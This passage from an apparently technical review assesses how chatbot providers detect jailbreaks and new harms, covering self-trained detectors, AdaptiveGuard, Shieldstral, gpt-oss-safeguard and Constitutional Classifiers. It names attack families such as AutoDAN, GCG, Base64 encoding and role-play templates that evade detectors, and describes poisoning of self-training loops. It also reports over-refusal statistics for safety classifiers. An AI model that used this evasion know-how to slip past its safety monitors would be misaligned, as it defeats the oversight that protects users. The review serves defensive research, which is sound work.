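The dataset probably made this easier than it would be on live traffic. Its 3,000 jailbreaks came from 76 templates, about 40 per template on average, so a jailbreak was often a new request inside a template the detector had already labelled. A false positive rate of 0.1% amounts to only about 20 of the benign requests. Piet and colleagues also left out the forums' benign prompts, which were mostly for role-playing and inventing fictional worlds, because they are not typical of how people use chatbots. A jailbreak detector is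 most likely to raise false alarms on harmless role-play, as Sangfor's guardrail did.

### When self-labels fall short

Self-training did worse when the first detector had only one week of human labels. At a 1% false positive rate, its recall was 97.5%, compared with 98.0% for a detector that was never retrained. The researchers ran this comparison only once, and the half-point difference is well within the two-point margin of error they found for the unretrained detector in their main experiment. At a 0.3% false positive rate, self-training was ahead, with 97.3% against 95.5%. Retraining with human labels, starting from the same week of data, had a clearer advantage over self-training, with 99.8% recall at both false positive rates.

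Retraining less often made the self-labels worse. With a one-week start and a 1% false positive rate, recall fell to 96.7% with monthly retraining and 96.3% with retraining every two months. The results also depended on the model. Starting from a full month of labels, self-training raised the recall of a model about a third of the size only from 93.5% to 94.6%, while human labels raised it to 99.7%. When the researchers froze the original model and retrained only a classifier on top, self-training lowered recall from 96.4% to 95.6%.

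To reduce computation, Piet and colleagues tried retraining on only the prompts about which the detector was least certain. These prompts are the most likely to show how jailbreaks are changing, but the detector is also the most likely to mislabel them. Recall fell from 99.8% to 97.8% with half of the data and to 96.8% with a tenth, both below the result without retraining.

Such prompts might be better candidates for human labelling. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) combines self-labels with human labels for selected informative examples. This matched full retraining while reducing labelling costs by up to 90%. The provider could do something similar, but if the detector confidently classifies a stalking conversation as harmless, its output gives the provider no reason to select that conversation for human labelling.

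### Why gradual change suits self-training

*Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) explains why self-training can keep up with slow change. A classifier's margin is the distance from the boundary between its two classes to the nearest examples. Suppose the margin is 1 and jailbreaks move by at most 0.6 each week. After the first week, none has crossed the boundary, so the detector labels them all correctly. If some boundary with a margin of 1 still exists, retraining on those labels restores that margin, and another move of 0.6 won't carry any jailbreak across. Without retraining, jailbreaks could move 1.2 in two weeks and end up on the benign side.

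This works perfectly only if the first detector makes no mistakes and has unlimited unlabelled data. Otherwise, each round can add to the errors of the last. In Kumar and colleagues' analysis, the upper limit on the detector's loss grows at each step by a factor of

2 ÷ (1 − s),

where s is the size of the shift divided by the margin. In the example, s is 0.6 and the factor is 5. Real detectors may do much better than this limit, but Kumar and colleagues also constructed cases in which the loss does grow exponentially. This helps to explain why Piet and colleagues needed a good starting detector. *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2025) tries to slow the build-up of errors by labelling one batch at a time and updating the model before it labels the next.

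Kumar and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits. They trained a classifier on nearly upright digits and tested it on digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees, where its accuracy was 31.9%. Self-training directly on the rotated digits raised accuracy to 33.0%. Self-training on unlabelled digits that rotated a little further at each step raised it to 87.9%. The gain was smaller on real photographs, when they classified school portraits by gender as styles changed between 1905 and 1973. Accuracy on the latest portraits rose from 75.3% without adaptation to 83.8% with gradual self-training.

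A second experiment with the digits is more relevant to novel harms. The researchers mixed in digits already rotated by 55 to 60 degrees, raising their share by five percentage points at each step. The data as a whole still changed slowly, but accuracy was only 33.5%, about the same as with no intermediate steps.

A novel harm usually arrives in this second way. Stalking might grow over a year from one conversation in a million to one in 10,000, but the first stalking conversation would resemble fraud or malware no more than the last. The detector therefore has no intermediate conversations from which to learn the new harm gradually.

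### Two unfamiliar attack families

To see how their detector handles an abrupt change, Piet and colleagues tested it on AutoDAN and GCG, two families of automated attack absent from the ten months of data. They made 1,600 prompts with AutoDAN and 1,200 with GCG, and about three quarters of each set drew harmful answers from a model. The table shows how many of those successful attacks were caught by the self-trained detector and by a second monitor that the researchers designed for unfamiliar attacks.

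| Attack family | Self-trained detector | Second monitor |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 10% | 51% |
| GCG | 14% | 79% |

The researchers did not include these attacks in the weekly retraining, so the test does not show whether unlabelled examples would have helped. The detector missed about 2,500 of the 2,800 prompts, counting those that drew no harmful answer. This suggests that self-training would have added the missed prompts to the next training set as benign if they had arrived in one week's traffic, much as FixMatch learned to classify aeroplanes as birds.

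### Detecting a jailbreak by its effect

The second monitor measures a prompt's effect on a model rather than its resemblance to past attacks. It starts with conversations in which an automatic moderation tool classifies the model's answer as harmful. A language model then separates the harmful request from the wording around it, and the monitor tries the same wording with ten other harmful requests, each for a different kind of harm. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor flags the original prompt. It needs no labelled jailbreaks, and its performance did not decline over the ten months.

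On the main dataset, the monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that drew harmful answers and 81.5% of all jailbreaks, with a false positive rate of 1%. The false alarms had two main causes. Sometimes the model answered a harmful request that contained no jailbreak, and also answered the substituted requests. These count as errors for a jailbreak detector, but a provider would probably want to see them. In other cases, the moderation tool reacted to words such as "wound", "abuse" or "harm" in an innocent conversation, for example when a user asked for a summary of a survey about how parents learn about child abuse.

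At one false alarm per 100 benign conversations, the provider would get about 40,000 false alarms from its 4 million conversations. Piet and colleagues therefore suggest using the monitor to alert analysts to possible new attacks, and doubt that it suits automatic retraining. It could still be useful alongside the main detector, because it caught three quarters of the jailbreaks that got past the self-trained detector and drew harmful answers. These made up 57% of the jailbreaks that the self-trained detector missed.

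The later *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) does automate the feedback. When a prompt passes the input check but leads to an answer that the output check flags, the system stores the prompt as a known attack, and the input check can then match similar prompts against it. When the system started without its usual store of examples, this feedback raised its detection rate from 3.3% to 80% after an average of 90 attacks. The output check thus labels the unfamiliar attacks that self-training mislabels. But whenever it misjudged an answer, it would mislabel the prompt too, and the survey about child abuse could end up in the store as a known attack.

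Judging whether a jailbreak succeeded is difficult. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that automatic judges define success differently, so one may accept an answer that another rejects. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) checked 40 answers that a widely used judge had marked as harmful. Only three met a stricter standard, which required harm that someone could act on.

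### Holding out one type of jailbreak

Other researchers have reported much higher recall on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, removed one type of jailbreak at a time from the training data of BERT, a small language model, and tested it on that type. The results for the five types were:

| Type removed from training | Recall |
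|---|---|
| Superior model | 100% |
| Sudo mode | 100% |
| Simulated jailbreaking | 96% |
| Character role-play | 96% |
| Ethical appeal | 92% |

Average recall on familiar types was 98%, so removing a type made little difference. Hawkins and colleagues give no false positive rate for these tests, but accuracy was 99%. If nine tenths of the test prompts were harmless, as in the full dataset, the false positive rate was probably below 2%.

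The results most likely differ from those for AutoDAN and GCG because these types have a lot in common. People wrote them and shared them online, often using the same words, such as "OpenAI", "ethical" and "guidelines". The first three types in the table also belong to one broader group, so removing one left two closely related types in the training data. Ethical appeals, which Hawkins and colleagues consider the most distinct, had the lowest recall. Classifiers with an accuracy of just over 80% assigned many of the type labels, so some examples of the type under test probably stayed in the training data.

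Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, measured the effect of distance directly by holding out each of eleven attack methods in turn and testing whether a monitor raised an alarm when a stream of attacks switched to the unfamiliar method. The two main versions of the monitor raised an alarm in 46% and 65% of these streams, and raised false alarms in fewer than 1% of streams that switched between familiar methods. Detection rates rose with a method's distance from the most similar known one (correlation 0.98). However, the streams contained only attacks, so the test cannot establish whether the monitor would mistake a new harmless activity for a new attack.

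A detector can have a good overall score and still miss almost every attack in one family. Tehabsim and colleagues used twelve attack families to test detectors that examine a language model's internal activity. One detector, MTK, compares each prompt with labelled malicious and harmless examples. On Llama-3, it had an AUROC of 0.92 for the SAA family but caught 0.2% of those attacks at a nominal false positive rate of 5%. At a 1% false positive rate, none of these internal-activity detectors averaged more than 42% recall across the twelve families.

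As with the radio signals, labels for one attack can make others harder to detect. Adding examples that resembled SAA raised MTK's recall on SAA to 100% but lowered its average recall on the other eleven families from 79% to 73%. With another model, Mistral, the same change lowered recall on SAA from 44% to 32% and on the other families from 47% to 10%.

Tehabsim and colleagues also found that unfamiliar harmless prompts caused more false alarms. They set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of a curated collection of instructions, but it flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. Resetting the threshold on real prompts removed most of the extra false alarms but reduced recall. A provider that tests a detector only on the harmless prompts it has collected could therefore seriously underestimate false alarms on new kinds of harmless activity.

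### Adaptive attackers and new subjects

Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't design prompts to evade it. This assumption favours self-training, because drift may be slower when nobody is steering it. Self-training also lets users influence the detector, since every prompt the detector wrongly accepts joins the next training set. Ming and colleagues kept staff review in Sangfor's retraining loop partly because it makes the loop harder to poison.

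The more important limit for the provider is that these tests cover new attack styles but not new harm categories. Piet and colleagues drew the harmful requests at random from one pool for the whole ten months, so the range of harmful subjects stayed the same while the templates changed. Their detector learned to recognise the wording that people put around a harmful request. A stalker who asks in plain language where someone lives uses no such wording, so the detector would have no basis for flagging the question.

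Detection by effect has a similar gap. The second monitor examines a conversation only if the moderation tool flags the model's answer as harmful, and its ten test requests all concern already-named harms. If the tool has no category for stalking, it will probably accept a helpful answer about tracking a phone. Adding the category would not fully solve the problem, because the same answer could help a stalker follow a former partner or help a family find a parent who has wandered off.

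## AdaptiveGuard and the flagging of unfamiliar prompts

A self-trained detector adds the attacks it misses to its training data as harmless examples. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) instead present a guardrail that treats any prompt unlike its training data as a probable jailbreak and learns to block similar prompts. They developed it with Transurban, a toll-road operator whose customer-service chatbot might be asked how to drive through a toll point without paying.

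The assumption that unfamiliar prompts are likely to be harmful has some support. Llama Guard, a standard guardrail, caught 72% of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts but only 12% of the same prompts in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. Few people have an innocent reason to send Base64 to a toll company's chatbot, but unfamiliarity is much weaker evidence of harm in prompts to a general-purpose chatbot.

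### How AdaptiveGuard measures unfamiliarity

AdaptiveGuard is built on GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters. Yang and colleagues trained it to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, using 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe examples from Aegis. All the examples were shorter than 100 characters, to match the length of customers' questions.

They also added an auxiliary loss that uses 17,176 jailbreak prompts from another public collection. The classifier produces two outputs for each prompt, z₁ for "safe" and z₂ for "unsafe". Apart from a scaling constant, the auxiliary loss combines them into an energy:

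s = −ln(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂))

A large output for either class gives a low energy. Training penalises an ordinary prompt whose energy is above one limit and a jailbreak whose energy is below another. For example, a prompt with outputs of 2.9 and 0.6 has an energy of about −3. With made-up limits of −4 and −1, the penalty is (−3 + 4)² = 1 if the prompt is ordinary and (−1 + 3)² = 4 if it is a jailbreak. Training uses these jailbreaks as labelled examples of unfamiliar prompts, without ever labelling them "unsafe".

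To score a new prompt, AdaptiveGuard uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from a centre relative to the usual spread in each direction. The network turns the prompt into a vector f(x), the average of its internal representations in the second-to-last layer. Yang and colleagues compute the average vector μ for the safe training prompts, another for the unsafe ones, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes the spread around both centres. The distance to the centre of class c is

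√((f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)),

and the novelty score is the smaller of the two distances.

Suppose the vectors have only two coordinates, which are uncorrelated and have a typical spread of 2 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. The safe centre is at (0, 0) and the unsafe centre is at (8, 0).

- A prompt at (3, 0) is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 from the safe centre and 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5 from the unsafe one, so it scores 1.5.
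- A prompt at (0, 2) is 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 from the safe centre and √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7, from the unsafe one, so it scores 4.

The second prompt is closer to the safe centre in ordinary distance, but prompts rarely vary that much vertically, so it is the more unusual of the two. With a threshold of 3, AdaptiveGuard would flag only that one. If a family's question about location sharing were at (0, 2) and a jailbreak at (0, −2), both would score 4, because the score doesn't depend on which side of the centre a prompt is on.

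Yang and colleagues set the real threshold at the 99th percentile of the training prompts' own scores.

### Ten kinds of jailbreak

AdaptiveGuard's main test used 1,050 harmful Aegis prompts rewritten with ten attack methods, including role-play templates, ciphers and translation into Zulu. It also included 954 ordinary Aegis prompts, some of them harmful. The detector had to flag only the jailbreaks as unfamiliar. It achieved 96.8% precision, 95.5% recall and an F1 of 96.1%, better than three other novelty scores.

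Only 314 of the 954 ordinary prompts were safe, and all of them came from the same source as the training data, so the test included no novel benign activity. The published figures imply about 33 false alarms, or 3.5% of the ordinary prompts, which is more than three times the 1% that the threshold allows on the training data. If all 33 were safe prompts, the false positive rate on safe prompts would be 10.5%.

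Superficial differences such as length may explain some of the high recall. Jailbreak templates can run to several paragraphs, while every training prompt had fewer than 100 characters. A detector that reacted to length would catch the templates, but it would also flag a long letter pasted in for proofreading. Some attack types may also not have been new, since the auxiliary jailbreaks could include versions of popular templates.

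### When attacks are rare

Precision was high partly because jailbreaks made up 52% of the test set. If only one prompt in 1,000 were a new attack, then out of a million prompts the detector would flag 955 of the 1,000 attacks and about 34,600 of the other 999,000 prompts. Only about 2.7% of its alarms would be real.

For half of the alarms to be real, false alarms would have to equal detected attacks. If π is the share of attacks and R is recall, the required false positive rate is

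πR ÷ (1 − π) = 0.001 × 0.955 ÷ 0.999,

or about 0.096%, a thirty-sixth of the rate in the test. The table repeats the calculation for other attack rates, with recall held at 95.5%.

| New attacks in traffic | Alarms that are real at 3.5% false positives | False positive rate for half to be real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 22% | 0.96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.7% | 0.096% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.28% | 0.0096% |

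The last row covers stalking, and the calculation generously assumes that stalking is as easy to detect as a cipher. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss more attacks. Confirming a false-alarm rate as low as 0.096% would also take a larger test. Researchers would need about 3,100 ordinary prompts to be 95% confident of that rate, even if none of them raised a false alarm.

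Better novelty detection can't solve the whole problem. In the earlier example with 700 novel benign conversations and 100 novel harmful ones, even a perfect novelty detector would flag all 800, and only one in eight of those would be harmful.

### Updating on false alarms

When AdaptiveGuard flags a prompt, it updates a small set of added parameters and leaves the original network unchanged. Yang and colleagues tested this one attack type at a time and held back 50 prompts of each type to measure progress. The guardrail reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates.

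The updates used only the remaining 492 jailbreaks, all of which the detector had correctly flagged. A deployed system has no labels to separate correct flags from false alarms. At one attack per 1,000 prompts, about 36 of every 37 updates would use something other than a new attack. If the classifier learned from harmless prompts as quickly as it learned from jailbreaks, two flagged conversations about an ageing parent might be enough to make it block many other conversations on that subject.

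After each update, Yang and colleagues checked for side effects by measuring F1 on the 954 ordinary prompts, and it stayed at about 85%. Those prompts come from the original training source, so the check probably wouldn't reveal if the guardrail had learned to block a whole new kind of harmless activity.

An F1 of 85% is also only about five points better than the guardrail would score by flagging every prompt. Because 640 of the 954 prompts are unsafe, flagging them all would give an F1 of 80%, if unsafe is the positive class. When Yang and colleagues updated all the parameters instead of a small set, the guardrail caught every held-back jailbreak but its F1 was 80.0% to 80.1%, which suggests that it was flagging almost everything. The smaller updates evidently avoided this, but the result shows why a system that learns only from suspected attacks also needs a steady supply of harmless examples.

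### Harms that look ordinary

AdaptiveGuard's detector can also miss new harms. Ming and colleagues tested it on the six threats that Sangfor's guardrail had let through. Prompts in two new harm categories, misinformation about territorial sovereignty and about physical harm, were not unusually worded, so the detector did not flag them and the guardrail never adapted. The guardrail's F1 on territorial sovereignty misinformation was 19 out of 100.

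On the other four threats, the detector flagged between 20% and 60% of the examples. About half of each batch was harmless, so these figures don't show how many attacks it found. Ming and colleagues then trained AdaptiveGuard on the whole batch to give it the best chance. Its F1 on gambling facilitation reached 86, but that result depended on examples that its own detector would not have supplied.

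In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for treating unfamiliar prompts as unsafe. They argue that describing safe use is easier than listing every harm. Their detector learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. It compares each new prompt with its nearest neighbours in three text representations and flags prompts that don't fit the pattern of the safe set. At 95% recall on a set of offensive posts, its false positive rate was 2.0%, compared with 75.2% for DuoGuard, a conventional guardrail.

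However, the harmless items in that comparison came from collections of instructions for chatbots. The detector may therefore have learned partly to tell social media posts from instructions, and the test included no harmless posts to check this. Plainly worded harms were much harder to detect. When set to catch 95% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, the better version of the detector also flagged 81% of the safe ones. On OR-Bench, which tests whether systems overreact to harmless prompts that look alarming, its false positive rate was 22%, compared with 15% for a version of Llama Guard.

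Ganguly and colleagues also tried using mathematics problems as the safe set. Nearly every novelty detector could then pick out questions about cooking, literature and philosophy. This is useful for a mathematics tutor meant to stay on its subject. Transurban could likewise decline questions unrelated to tolls with little inconvenience to its customers, but a general-purpose chatbot that did the same would refuse ordinary requests.

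A narrower definition of "unfamiliar" may help. In *SelfGuard*, Jing, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a detector for prompts that combine text and pictures. They distort harmless pairs in ways that resemble attacks, for example by mismatching the picture and the text or inserting a harmful concept. The detector learns to recognise these distortions instead of reacting to anything unusual. Training also includes harmless changes, such as paraphrased questions and cropped pictures, so that the detector learns to ignore them.

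### A statistical limit on false alarms

Qian and colleagues' monitor for unseen jailbreak sources also uses a Mahalanobis distance, but it examines a stream of prompts and has a mathematical limit on false alarms. It tests the null hypothesis, or default claim, that the stream comes from one of the known attack methods.

The monitor first calculates a conformal p-value for each prompt and each known attack method. This is roughly the share of that method's past prompts that were at least as unusual as the new one. If 4 of 99 past role-play attacks were at least as far from the role-play centre as the new prompt, the p-value is (4 + 1) ÷ (99 + 1) = 0.05. The evidence against role-play is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0.

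One version of the monitor averages this evidence over the last ten prompts for each method, then takes the smallest average. If the averages are 2.9 for role-play and 0.9 for ciphers, the recent prompts fit ciphers well enough and the monitor raises no alarm. If they are 2.9 and 2.6, the prompts fit neither method. The monitor raises an alarm when the smallest average stays above a threshold, 2.39 in one experiment, for three prompts in a row.

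Qian and colleagues prove that the chance of a false alarm falls exponentially as the threshold rises above the average evidence expected from a familiar method. The guarantee is loose at realistic sample sizes. With 99 past prompts per method and a threshold of 2.39, it limits the chance of a false alarm at any one moment to roughly 12%. The monitor did much better when the researchers repeated the experiment with nearly the same threshold, raising an alarm in 10 of 2,425 streams from a single known method, or 0.4%.

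A provider could replace the known attack methods with known activities, such as homework and programming. The limit would then cover alarms about those activities, but not alarms about families setting up location sharing. That activity is new, so the test correctly rejects the null hypothesis. A user who alternated between homework and programming might also set off an alarm, because the test requires all ten prompts to fit a single known activity.

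### Measuring a detector at its working threshold

AUROC measures how reliably a detector ranks attacks above harmless prompts. It equals the detector's recall averaged over every false positive rate from 0% to 100%, including rates that no provider could tolerate. Tehabsim and colleagues argue that developers should judge a detector mainly by its performance at the threshold they will use.

MTK's results on the language model Llama-2 show that recall can be low even when AUROC is high. For the SAA family of attacks, MTK had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 11% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4%. At a false positive rate of 7.6%, it caught all of them. Almost all the attacks had scores just below the first threshold, so a slightly lower threshold was enough to catch them. Across four detectors and four language models, 11 of the 16 combinations had at least one sizeable attack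 family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more and recall below 20%.

Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the actual false positive rate on traffic similar to the deployed service's, along with recall for each attack family at a strict false positive limit, such as 1%. For detectors that compare prompts with stored examples, they recommend repeating the test with different examples. When they changed only the stored examples, MTK's recall on SAA with another model, Mistral, ranged from 0% to 100%.

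Other detectors besides MTK also raise more false alarms on real users' prompts than on curated ones. When Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on curated instructions, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the intended 5% false positive rate on real conversations from WildChat. Thresholds set on one collection of real prompts carried over better to another. AdaptiveGuard's threshold comes from a curated collection, so 3.5% is probably an underestimate for live traffic. A provider should also report false positives separately for each new harmless activity it knows about, since an average over all real traffic would hide a high rate on a small group.

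### Choosing what people read

Using novelty scores to choose conversations for human review is easier to defend than using them to block conversations. A false alarm in review takes up a reviewer's time, but no user loses access. The score doesn't have to be precise, as long as new harms are more common among the flagged conversations than in the traffic as a whole.

The improvement over random sampling equals recall divided by the share of traffic flagged. Suppose a score flags 3.5% of the provider's 4 million conversations, including half of the 400 stalking conversations. Reviewers would have 200 examples among 140,000 conversations, or one in 700 instead of one in 10,000. That precision is far too low for automatic blocking, but it would make clustering and human review about 14 times as productive. If the score flagged stalking conversations at the same 3.5% rate as everything else,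 it would be no better than a random sample.

Sangfor uses its own novelty score in this way. The score measures distance in a general-purpose text representation that reflects meaning, which may help with new subjects that AdaptiveGuard's detector would score as ordinary. Sangfor recalculates the threshold whenever it retrains the guardrail, so a harm stops counting as novel once the guardrail has learned it. The provider could do the same for harmless activities by adding the families' conversations to the training data with the right label. Similar conversations would then score lower, and reviewers wouldn't have to keep clearing the same group.

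The score can still miss a harm that looks familiar. Ming and colleagues say that new harm categories are discovered mainly through customers, which suggests that Sangfor has so far found few of them with its novelty score. A provider should therefore also have its reviewers check a random sample of conversations that the score did not flag.

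## Guardrails that take a written definition of a new harm

A reviewer who finds a few stalking conversations can describe the harm in a sentence long before anyone has labelled enough examples to retrain a guardrail. Unlabelled traffic alone doesn't show which of two unfamiliar activities is harmful, but the reviewer can state in the definition that secretly following a former partner is harmful and looking after a parent is not.

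A provider can pass the definition to a guardrail together with each conversation, or it can train a classifier on thousands of conversations that a language model has written to fit the definition. Neither approach requires a labelled example of stalking, much as some image methods need only the names of new classes.

### One question per conversation

Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (July 2026), in *Shieldstral*, turn moderation into a series of yes-or-no questions. Their guardrail, a language model with 3 billion parameters, receives an instruction about how strict to be, a question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the text or picture to check. It computes one number for "yes" and one for "no", and the score is

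s = exp(z_yes) ÷ (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)).

Suppose the provider asks whether a conversation helps someone secretly track another person, and the two numbers are 2.0 and 0.5. The score is about 0.82, above the threshold of 0.5, so the guardrail flags the conversation. To cover another harm, the provider writes another question.

The training data pairs the same text with different questions, so the guardrail can't succeed just by recognising that something is dangerous. Most of the 54.1 million examples come from existing datasets. For another 4.4 million, a language model rewrote harmless texts so that each contained one kind of harm but not a closely related kind, then wrote a question about each of the two harms. The right answer is "yes" for the harm the text contains and "no" for the other.

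### New definitions of familiar harms

Calvi and colleagues designed one list of categories for generating training examples and another for testing. The training list has 11 broad classes and 73 narrow categories. The test list has 12 broad classes, 26 intermediate ones and 52 narrow ones, each with one fixed question, for 90 questions in all. No narrow category on one list exactly matches one on the other. For example, the training list has 15 categories about hate and harassment, while the test list has four.

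This is a fair test of whether a guardrail can follow a new definition, but a weak test of whether it can detect a new harm. Calvi and colleagues count 10 of the 12 broad test classes as having a counterpart in training, but their own comparison of the lists suggests that all 12 do, because the training class for criminal activity covers property crime, cybercrime and drug crimes.

The test is even weaker on harmless text, because the examples that should get a "no" describe a different harm. For each category, a language model wrote one text that fits it and one that fits a sibling category, and the guardrail had to say whether each text fits the first category. For physical violence, it should answer "yes" to an assault and "no" to a kidnapping. A guardrail could get every such pair right and still wrongly flag every text about a family setting up location sharing.

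Shieldstral's F1 on this test was 91.3%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is nearly seven times as large and writes out its reasoning before it answers, had the best score, 94.1%. The test category closest to stalking is probably doxxing, which means publishing someone's private details. In that category, Shieldstral scored 87.5% and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 93.4%.

These F1 scores are less impressive than they look. The researchers compared versions of Shieldstral on a similar set, where the right answer was "yes" for about 63% of the texts, so a guardrail that always answered "yes" would have an F1 score of about 77%. The table gives results on that set in percent. The last column, the share of sibling texts wrongly flagged, is estimated from the published figures.

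| Version | Recall | F1 | Sibling texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0 | 0 | about 0 |
| Public datasets | 46.0 | 61.1 | 8 |
| Public datasets and generated examples | 95.0 | 84.4 | 50 |
| Final version, merged from three models | 85.7 | 88.7 | 13 |

Adding the generated examples raised F1 by 23 points, but the guardrail then flagged about half of the texts it should have let through. Merging that model with two others removed most of the false alarms but lowered recall somewhat.

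The first row shows that pretraining alone did not enable this small model to apply a definition, since it never correctly answered "yes". The second row shows that training on labelled harms taught it to answer questions it had never seen. Even if the provider has no labelled examples of stalking, a guardrail like this has learned from millions of labelled examples of other harms, and quite possibly from some of stalking under another name.

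### Reading a whole policy

A full written policy has more room for exceptions than a single question. The guardrail in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) takes such a policy, reasons about how it applies to the content, and returns a verdict with the reasoning. A developer can read the reasoning, find a gap in the policy and rewrite the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI recommends this approach for emerging harms and for risks with too few examples to train a good classifier.

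The approach grew out of an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI first trained the tool on policy-labelling tasks, rewarding it when its judgements matched those of human experts. The tool learned from the experts' labels how to apply policies in general, so it could then apply a policy that had no labelled examples.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results for both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard. In the hardest test, the model received several policies at once and had to classify each item correctly under all of them. The other two tests used older public datasets.

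| Model | All policies correct | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The first column is a strict measure because the model has to be right about every policy at once. If a model were right about each of five policies 86% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all five right only 47% of the time. The public datasets cover familiar kinds of harm, so they can't measure how well the model applies a policy about a new harm.

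OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. Reading a policy is also slow and takes a lot of computing power. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of OpenAI's total compute. So in areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small classifiers to select what Safety Reasoner will examine. A provider that copied this arrangement could get little benefit from an excellent policy on stalking, because a small classifier not trained to detect stalking might not pass those conversations on.

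Other policy-reading guardrails do much better on the kind of policy they were designed for. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) compared guardrails on two benchmarks that supply their own rules, one created by the PolicyGuard research group and the other by the DynaGuard group. The table gives F1 in percent.

| Guardrail or model | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard-4B | 87.6 | 72.0 |
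| DynaGuard-4B | 59.3 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.8 | 76.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.0 | 75.3 |
| UniGuard-0.6B | 64.8 | 74.9 |

DynaGuard's confidence also became less reliable on the unfamiliar benchmark. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 19 points to 46, so the provider couldn't rely on low confidence scores to identify policies the guardrail had misread. Pham and colleagues designed UniGuard to work across formats such as chats and records of an AI agent's actions, but they do not claim that it is robust to entirely new policies or areas of harm.

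### Training on examples written from two lists

Anthropic's researchers have used written definitions to produce training data. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of restricted content and another of permitted content. The published example concerns chemical weapons.

1. A language model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests writes requests that cover both lists, and then writes harmful and harmless answers.
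2. The researchers remove accidental refusals and create further versions by translating, paraphrasing and disguising the requests as jailbreaks.
3. They train one classifier to check what users type and another to check the main model's answer as it appears. Both also learn from a pool of ordinary harmless material.

For stalking, the first list might include finding a former partner's address and hiding a tracker in someone's car. The second might include setting up location sharing with an elderly parent and checking one's own phone for spyware. The classifier would then learn from thousands of harmless conversations about location tracking. Most methods based on unlabelled data never label such conversations as harmless.

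To test the effect of the permitted list, Sharma and colleagues trained a version of the classifier without the examples generated from it, keeping only the pool of ordinary harmless material. Including those examples improved robustness by over 40%, probably because they helped the classifier recognise the harmless queries used to set its threshold. In preliminary experiments, the researchers also reduced false alarms by finding topics that one version refused too often and adding them to the permitted list for the next.

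The permitted list for chemical weapons covers harmless chemistry, such as the properties of cleaning products, harmless subjects unrelated to chemistry, such as gardening, and other kinds of harm, such as ransomware attacks, fake IDs and planning a school shooting. Sharma and colleagues included the other harms because the classifier only had to detect chemical weapons, and it did so less well when any of the three parts was left out.

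This is sensible if other safeguards deal with ransomware and shootings, but a provider trying to discover a harm that nobody has named needs the opposite. The classifier learns to treat serious harms as harmless whenever they fall outside the definition, so a stalking classifier built the same way might learn to ignore blackmail.

Classifiers built on a safety-trained model did worse than those built on the same model before safety training. Sharma and colleagues suggest this was because the safety-trained model already had a broader definition of harm, which conflicted with theirs. For example, it may have treated all discussion of explosives as harmful.

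### False refusals close to the definition

The first prototype resisted attacks well but refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. The later version, for chemical weapons, cut the success rate of a set of jailbreaks from 86% to below 5% with far fewer false refusals. The false refusal rate depended on how close users came to the forbidden subject.

| Material | Refused because of the classifiers |
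|---|---|
| All Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| Users' conversations about chemistry | 3.4% |
| MMLU chemistry questions | 1.5% |
| GPQA chemistry questions, which are much harder | 26% |

Chemistry conversations were about nine times as likely to trigger a refusal as conversations in general. The overall refusal rate is low mainly because few people ask a chatbot about advanced chemistry. Larger classifiers refused fewer of the technical questions at the same level of robustness, so the problem was partly that the classifiers were not good enough at chemistry.

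*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor system with a lower overall refusal rate. A classifier that needs very little compute reads the main model's internal activations during every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which evaluates the user's request and the model's answer together. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one serious weakness, but no single method that extracted detailed answers to all eight test questions.

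Comparing the 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, as Cunningham and colleagues do, overstates the effect of the new design. Their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, so most of the reduction apparently came from other changes.

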